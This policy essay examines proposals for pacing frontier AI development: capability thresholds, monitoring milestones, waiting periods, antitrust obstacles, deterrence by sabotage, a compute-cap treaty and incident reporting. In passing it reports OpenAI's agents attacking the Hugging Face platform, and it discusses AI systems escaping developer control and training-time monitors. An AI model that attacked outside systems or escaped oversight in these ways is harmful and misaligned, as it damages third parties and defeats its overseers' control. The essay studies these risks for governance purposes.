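The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it had not yet specified those safeguards when it found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened security and suspended activities that fell short of the new requirements, but let other work on the model continue. OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached the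 threshold, but it still had to work out the conditions for continuing after the model had arrived.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and an indefinite hold on its largest planned run. Automated monitors now examine what models do during training. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Its stated reasons for slowing down included both the threshold and a recent incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

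The Critical threshold for self-improvement would be harder to use. One of its two indicators is that AI produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks each) "for several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would confirm the crossing only after about three more generations. The other indicator, a research agent better than any human, could give an earlier warning, but people may disagree about whether a model qualifies. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the threshold unmeasurable and too permissive, and proposes a halt when an independent body finds that AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two months.

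### Shared limits proposed in late 2026

In November, Pachocki proposed successive limits, the first of which would hold until developers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour (quoted by Davidmanheim). His example of a "concrete milestone" is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

The condition suits the danger because developers would have to improve their oversight before building models that are harder to oversee. However, nobody can say when the research will succeed, so the first limit might last two months or ten years. Developers would also need to agree on what counts as success, since a new monitor could work well on existing models and fail on the next ones. If one company reached the milestone, the others should have to show that they used the new method before they passed the limit as well. OpenAI employees stressed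 that Pachocki was not making a specific proposal.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman added that the limits can rise as human abilities grow and as confidence in safety measures increases.

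Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the two men do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. A limit that rises can still hold developers back if the condition for raising it is strict, so the education technologist Stephen Downes goes too far in concluding that they were really saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). But confidence in safety can also grow without better evidence, and the principles do not name anyone who could tell whether that had happened.

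On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He also wants capability thresholds that block training or release unless there is evidence that safety and security have kept up.

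| | Pachocki | Sam Altman and Brockman | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the limit | A level of perplexity and other measures | A level of ability relative to people | A new model with significantly greater ability |
| What lifts it | A milestone in monitoring | Sufficient safeguards | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Who decides | Not specified | Not specified | The law and a qualified agency |

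Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. During that time, it will not use a model that advances the frontier to research ways of making later models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei describes this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Another of these steps is a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic has better tools for detecting misuse.

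### Evidence compared with waiting

A waiting period is easier to check than a safety argument. An inspector needs to know when training ended and what the company has used the model for since then. A simple model shows how much difference a wait makes. Suppose that progress each month is proportional to the ability of the best model researchers may use, and that ability would double every *D* months without a wait. With a wait of *w* months, researchers have to use an older model. If ability now doubles every *D*′ months, the older model is weaker than the newest by a factor of 2^(*w*/*D*′), and each doubling takes longer by the same factor:

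*D*′ = *D* × 2^(*w*/*D*′).

| Doubling time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.3 months | 7.8 months |
| 2 months | 2.3 months | 3.1 months | 3.6 months |

The same wait has a greater effect when progress is fast. A 60-day wait lengthens a six-month doubling time by about a fifth and a two-month doubling time by more than half. This supports Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. But ability still grows exponentially, and the 14-day wait has little effect in either case.

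More detailed models also predict modest delays. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects a 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the value of gaining "an extra year or two", which is far longer than any of these delays.

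In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considered a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough. A wait also ends whether or not anyone has found the model to be safe, unless an agency extends it. Under a strict evidence rule, development cannot pass the threshold while doubt about the model's safety remains.

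Developers could also get around a wait through salami tactics, by releasing a series of modestly improved models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. The exemption for safety research is another weak point, because some methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful for building the next one.

Rules that require evidence have weaknesses that a waiting period avoids. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) examines a rule under which companies would have to make a safety case, a detailed argument that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Auditors could halt development if the argument did not convince them. Westover's main objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contested judgements under heavy pressure to approve,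 and companies might continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

Westover also thinks such a rule would stop companies too late, when they are already close to danger. If a company has poor security, others could steal its new methods even if it never builds a dangerous model. Anthropic seems to accept part of this. It wrote in an October roadmap that rules on dangerous models may need to be accompanied by measures on the speed of research, and it planned a policy on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

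A fixed minimum wait and an evidence rule work better together. The wait would give auditors time to test a model and would not depend on their judgement. The evidence rule could then prevent the developer from proceeding if the tests went badly. This would still require an auditor with the authority to refuse permission, which a company's self-imposed commitment does not provide.

### What builds up behind a closed gate

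Overhang reduces the delay that a limit causes but does not necessarily eliminate it. Suppose a developer normally advances by one unit a month. A limit holds for a year while the developer's methods improve at half the usual rate, so six units of progress build up unused. In the two months after the limit lifts, the developer uses all six and makes two units of ordinary progress. After fourteen months, it has advanced by eight units. Without the limit it would have advanced by fourteen, so it is still six months behind.

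The limit therefore causes a lasting delay. But for those two months the developer advances at four times its usual speed, so under the earlier spacing rule, thresholds would have to be four times as far apart. If the limit rose by only one unit a month instead of lifting all at once, the developer would make no sudden jump and would remain a full year behind.

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, not just a cap on perplexity. If companies move chips from capability research to other work, they can move them back. During a waiting period, a company already has the stronger model and could start using it immediately. Overhang can also help outsiders, who may steal the methods and use them without observing the limit. Larsen and colleagues consider overhang a net harm only if the later acceleration does more harm than the extra time did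 good.

Although they favour a perplexity limit, they think other ways of slowing progress would help more. Present models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human researchers. That AI could then probably find ways to build more capable systems within the limit. They consider the limit incomplete for this reason, but not harmful, because companies that had accepted one shared standard could add others. They would prefer to restrict progress in pretraining algorithms too, which would reduce the overhang but require much closer inspection of research.

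### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Companies that want to wait for each other face a legal obstacle in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause in developing and releasing AI models could look much the same to a court, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

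Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts the others' output. A formal agreement between the companies carries the greatest risk.

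For restraint to be stable, rivals need commitments, notice of each other's test results, verification and consequences for breaches, but these same features would help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement. Anthropic's 14-day wait probably raises little legal concern because the company adopted it alone, but rivals have not promised to match it. The common limits that Pachocki proposes could be riskier if companies formally bound each other to them.

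A safety justification might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that courts might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people with no part in the companies' dealings. But the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states could still discourage companies from making an agreement that might turn out to be legal.

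The US government could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance on which safety agreements courts should judge by their overall effects. A law would solve more of the problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's proposed waiting period would have the same advantage. In June 2026, Felstead considered legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

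## What rival states could do when a threshold is crossed

An act of Congress would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. A government that believes a rival state has crossed a threshold has to choose its own response, from a diplomatic protest to an attack. Graduated limits therefore involve two ladders, one for levels of AI capability and one for what states do when a rival crosses a threshold.

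Ideally, governments would match each threshold to a known response. Nobody did this for Iran, so it could not tell from its enrichment level alone what response to expect. Matching is difficult partly because a response has to deter the offender and still be worth carrying out for the responder. Sanctions can also take years to work, which may be acceptable at low thresholds but not at higher ones, where AI developers could pass one threshold only weeks after another.

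### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation in which a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to respond quickly and forcefully by disabling the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

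Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it alone could dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals have reason to act before the project succeeds, whichever outcome they expect. They also have the means, because large data centres are hard to defend. Putting one deep underground would add years to construction and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. If every state understands this, none should try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this position, and that it needs no lengthy treaty negotiations.

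Unlike withdrawing cooperation, sabotage stops a developer from reaching the next threshold, at least for a while. In the earlier inequality, the threat of sabotage reduces *G*, the gain from a breach, and adds to the penalty.

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder, which they want rivals to understand in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

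| Response | When a state would turn to it |
|---|---|
| Spying | Routinely, to learn what a rival is building |
| Covert sabotage | When a project looks "destabilizing" |
| Open cyberattack | When covert methods prove too limited |
| Physical attack on AI facilities | When the earlier measures fail |
| Wider hostilities | In dire circumstances |

These responses differ in kind, as Schelling recommended, so both sides can usually tell a cyberattack from a missile strike. But a state moves up this ladder because its previous response failed, whether or not the rival's AI has become more capable. The exception is the move from spying to sabotage, which depends on the AI project itself and is the least precisely defined step.

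### An unclear trigger

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage of its AI project if any rival believes the project poses an "unacceptable risk". The most nervous rival therefore sets the limit, and the developer may not know where it is. An intelligence recursion, their term for AI systems carrying out AI research with no human involvement, comes closest to a definite threshold. They calculate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. But companies can approach full automation one task at a time, so even this threshold is hard to define. Hendrycks and colleagues list the definition of escalation thresholds among "wicked problems", which have no clear test of success.

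A central objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND strategist Mazarr, is that rivals would have no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to advance unevenly across fields. Rivals would also have little reason to attack, because no single step would give one country control over the others. Mazarr doubts that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also block the attack.

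Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI development and make its infrastructure and society more resilient to attack.

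Events in 2026 support part of this forecast. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That is evidence against a long transition, but the transition could still happen in many small steps. Small, rapid steps may be the worst case for a state that relies on sabotage, because it would have no obvious moment to act and little time to find one.

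### Whether rivals would notice in time

Sabotage also requires a state to know what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a state might miss a real bid for dominance or mistakenly attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud computing service that needed many chips.

The commentary gives four reasons to expect such errors. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress might also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work is spread over many companies and sites. Finally, spying can raise tensions, because an agency that can watch a rival's research can also steal it.

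Some invented numbers show how serious false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. An intelligence agency would detect a real bid 90 per cent of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%.

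Nearly three-quarters of alarms would be false. An attack on this evidence would make sense only if the harm it would prevent were almost four times the harm it would do. If a second, independent check of the same quality also pointed to a bid, the probability of a bid would rise to 87 per cent. A state could therefore match its response to the strength of the evidence as well as to the size of the breach. A first alarm might justify a question or a request for an inspection, and a refusal would be some evidence of a bid. But the second check takes time, and a state that fears a sudden breakthrough may not wait for it.

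Hendrycks and colleagues suggest three ways states could monitor rivals' AI projects. They consider spying on AI companies relatively easy. They also think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. In the longer run, AI systems might examine a facility's code and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. AI Frontiers objects that such verifiers did not exist and might arrive only after progress had passed critical thresholds.

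Inspection is the strongest of the three answers, because it could distinguish ordinary data centres from dangerous projects before any attack. But inspectors need to know what to look for, so the rivals would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project. MAIM would then depend on much the same negotiation it was meant to make unnecessary.

### Two low limits instead of a rising series

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used in AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

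| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban's compute threshold is a hundred times lower than California's threshold for transparency rules. It was also below the training compute of some models already in use when the proposal appeared, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not modify them heavily. Kaplan found that a cap on pretraining loss leaves later improvements unrestricted, and the proposal's separate limit on further training partly closes that gap.

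Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. A rising series of limits would let developers approach the danger until a test showed that they should stop, and by then the dangerous model might already exist. Governments would then have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. Setting a limit too low delays useful products, but an error in the other direction could be impossible to correct.

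A low limit also allows more time to respond. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone cheating with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore make slow progress, and anyone who assembled a larger cluster would risk discovery before training anything.

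In an emergency, a technical body could revise the numbers in the draft immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China. The draft has no schedule for raising the limits. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

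A fixed limit on computation still becomes weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model trained at the 10²⁴ limit three years later would then match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Some advances come faster. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computation. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, and governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. This ban may be the hardest part to verify, since ideas are easier to hide than data centres.

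Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with action to disrupt a project. The later steps resemble MAIM, but the trigger is much clearer because the draft presumes, without proof of the developer's intent, that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Enforcement would be weakest if the United States or China broke the limits. The council can take new decisions only by consensus, so it could not act against either of them. Each would have to deter the other, as in any self-enforcing agreement.

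Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary pauses because armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. Inspections and chip tracking address the suspicion better than the military demand. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their treaty and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. At each step of their ladder, governments would therefore commit to more, while the permitted level of AI stayed low.

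### Reporting incidents without penalties

States could also agree on when to inform each other without agreeing on what to do next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident should go to the international level. The outcome is an escalation that mobilises other countries, an alert that shares information or offers help, or no action. Each government still decides how to respond.

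Some events lead to escalation immediately, even if nobody has been harmed yet. These include the theft of a highly dangerous model, expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control. For other incidents, assessors consider how severe the harm is, whether it could cross borders, and whether it is reversible.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten documented cases. Under the criteria, five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no action. A cyber-espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool warranted escalation. A platform that exposed 1.5 million login tokens warranted an alert. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin warranted no action because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Ten cases are enough to expose gaps in the criteria, but too few to show how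 often assessors would disagree.

Two features would also be useful for capability thresholds. Assessors would judge small incidents together if they share a cause and occur within a set period. A similar rule could count several slight breaches of an AI limit as one large one, which would make salami tactics less rewarding. The criteria also leave out intent, which investigators can rarely establish in the first hours, so states could report an event before arguing about its meaning. Kahn's ladder, by contrast, separated an accidental nuclear explosion from a deliberate one.

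The scheme depends on AI developers, who are often the first to see a danger and have the least incentive to report it. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour mandatory reporting. Even then, a company could cross an important capability threshold without any incident, and other countries would not learn of it.

### Whether one country can begin alone

Since an international agreement could take years, a country may have to decide whether to limit its own companies first. In September 2026, Amodei set out three steps, which need not come strictly in order: AI companies would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on AI chips throughout. In November, he called a pause "both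 infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project agrees that the United States can start by limiting its own companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less advanced models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

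A simple calculation shows how the two positions differ. Suppose China is six months behind and keeps its present speed. If American companies work at half speed, China catches up after a year, and the most advanced AI is then six months behind where it would have been. If they stop completely, China catches up after six months, and the delay is the same. As long as China keeps its speed, American companies can delay the frontier by no more than the length of their lead, however much they slow down. A rough version of the argument about copying is that Chinese progress would also fall by a quarter. In that case, American companies at half speed could keep their lead for two years and delay the frontier by one year.

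Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain around six months. Anthropic believes that stricter export controls and a crackdown on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That lead would be enough for the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes to gain, but not for the many years Lifland considers necessary. Much of the dispute between Amodei and Lifland about starting alone therefore depends on how long safety research will take, which neither can know.

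A pause and export controls also send different signals. China might read a pause as proof of good faith, or as a chance to catch up. Export controls let the United States slow down for longer without losing its lead, but China may see them as an attempt to keep it permanently behind.

### What the United States and China had agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The next exchange was due in November.

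Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in the December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. The leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and the United States had tightened its controls on AI chips shortly before the meeting (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

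The most specific commitment concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. The word "always" makes it an all-or-nothing rule, like "no gas", which makes it easy to understand. Compliance would be much harder to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved one. The rule also does not limit how capable an AI system may become.

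By early December, no report of the talks had mentioned a capability threshold or an agreed response to a breach. The incident channel could still help one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for a bid for dominance. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. The two governments could do this before agreeing on where to set any threshold.
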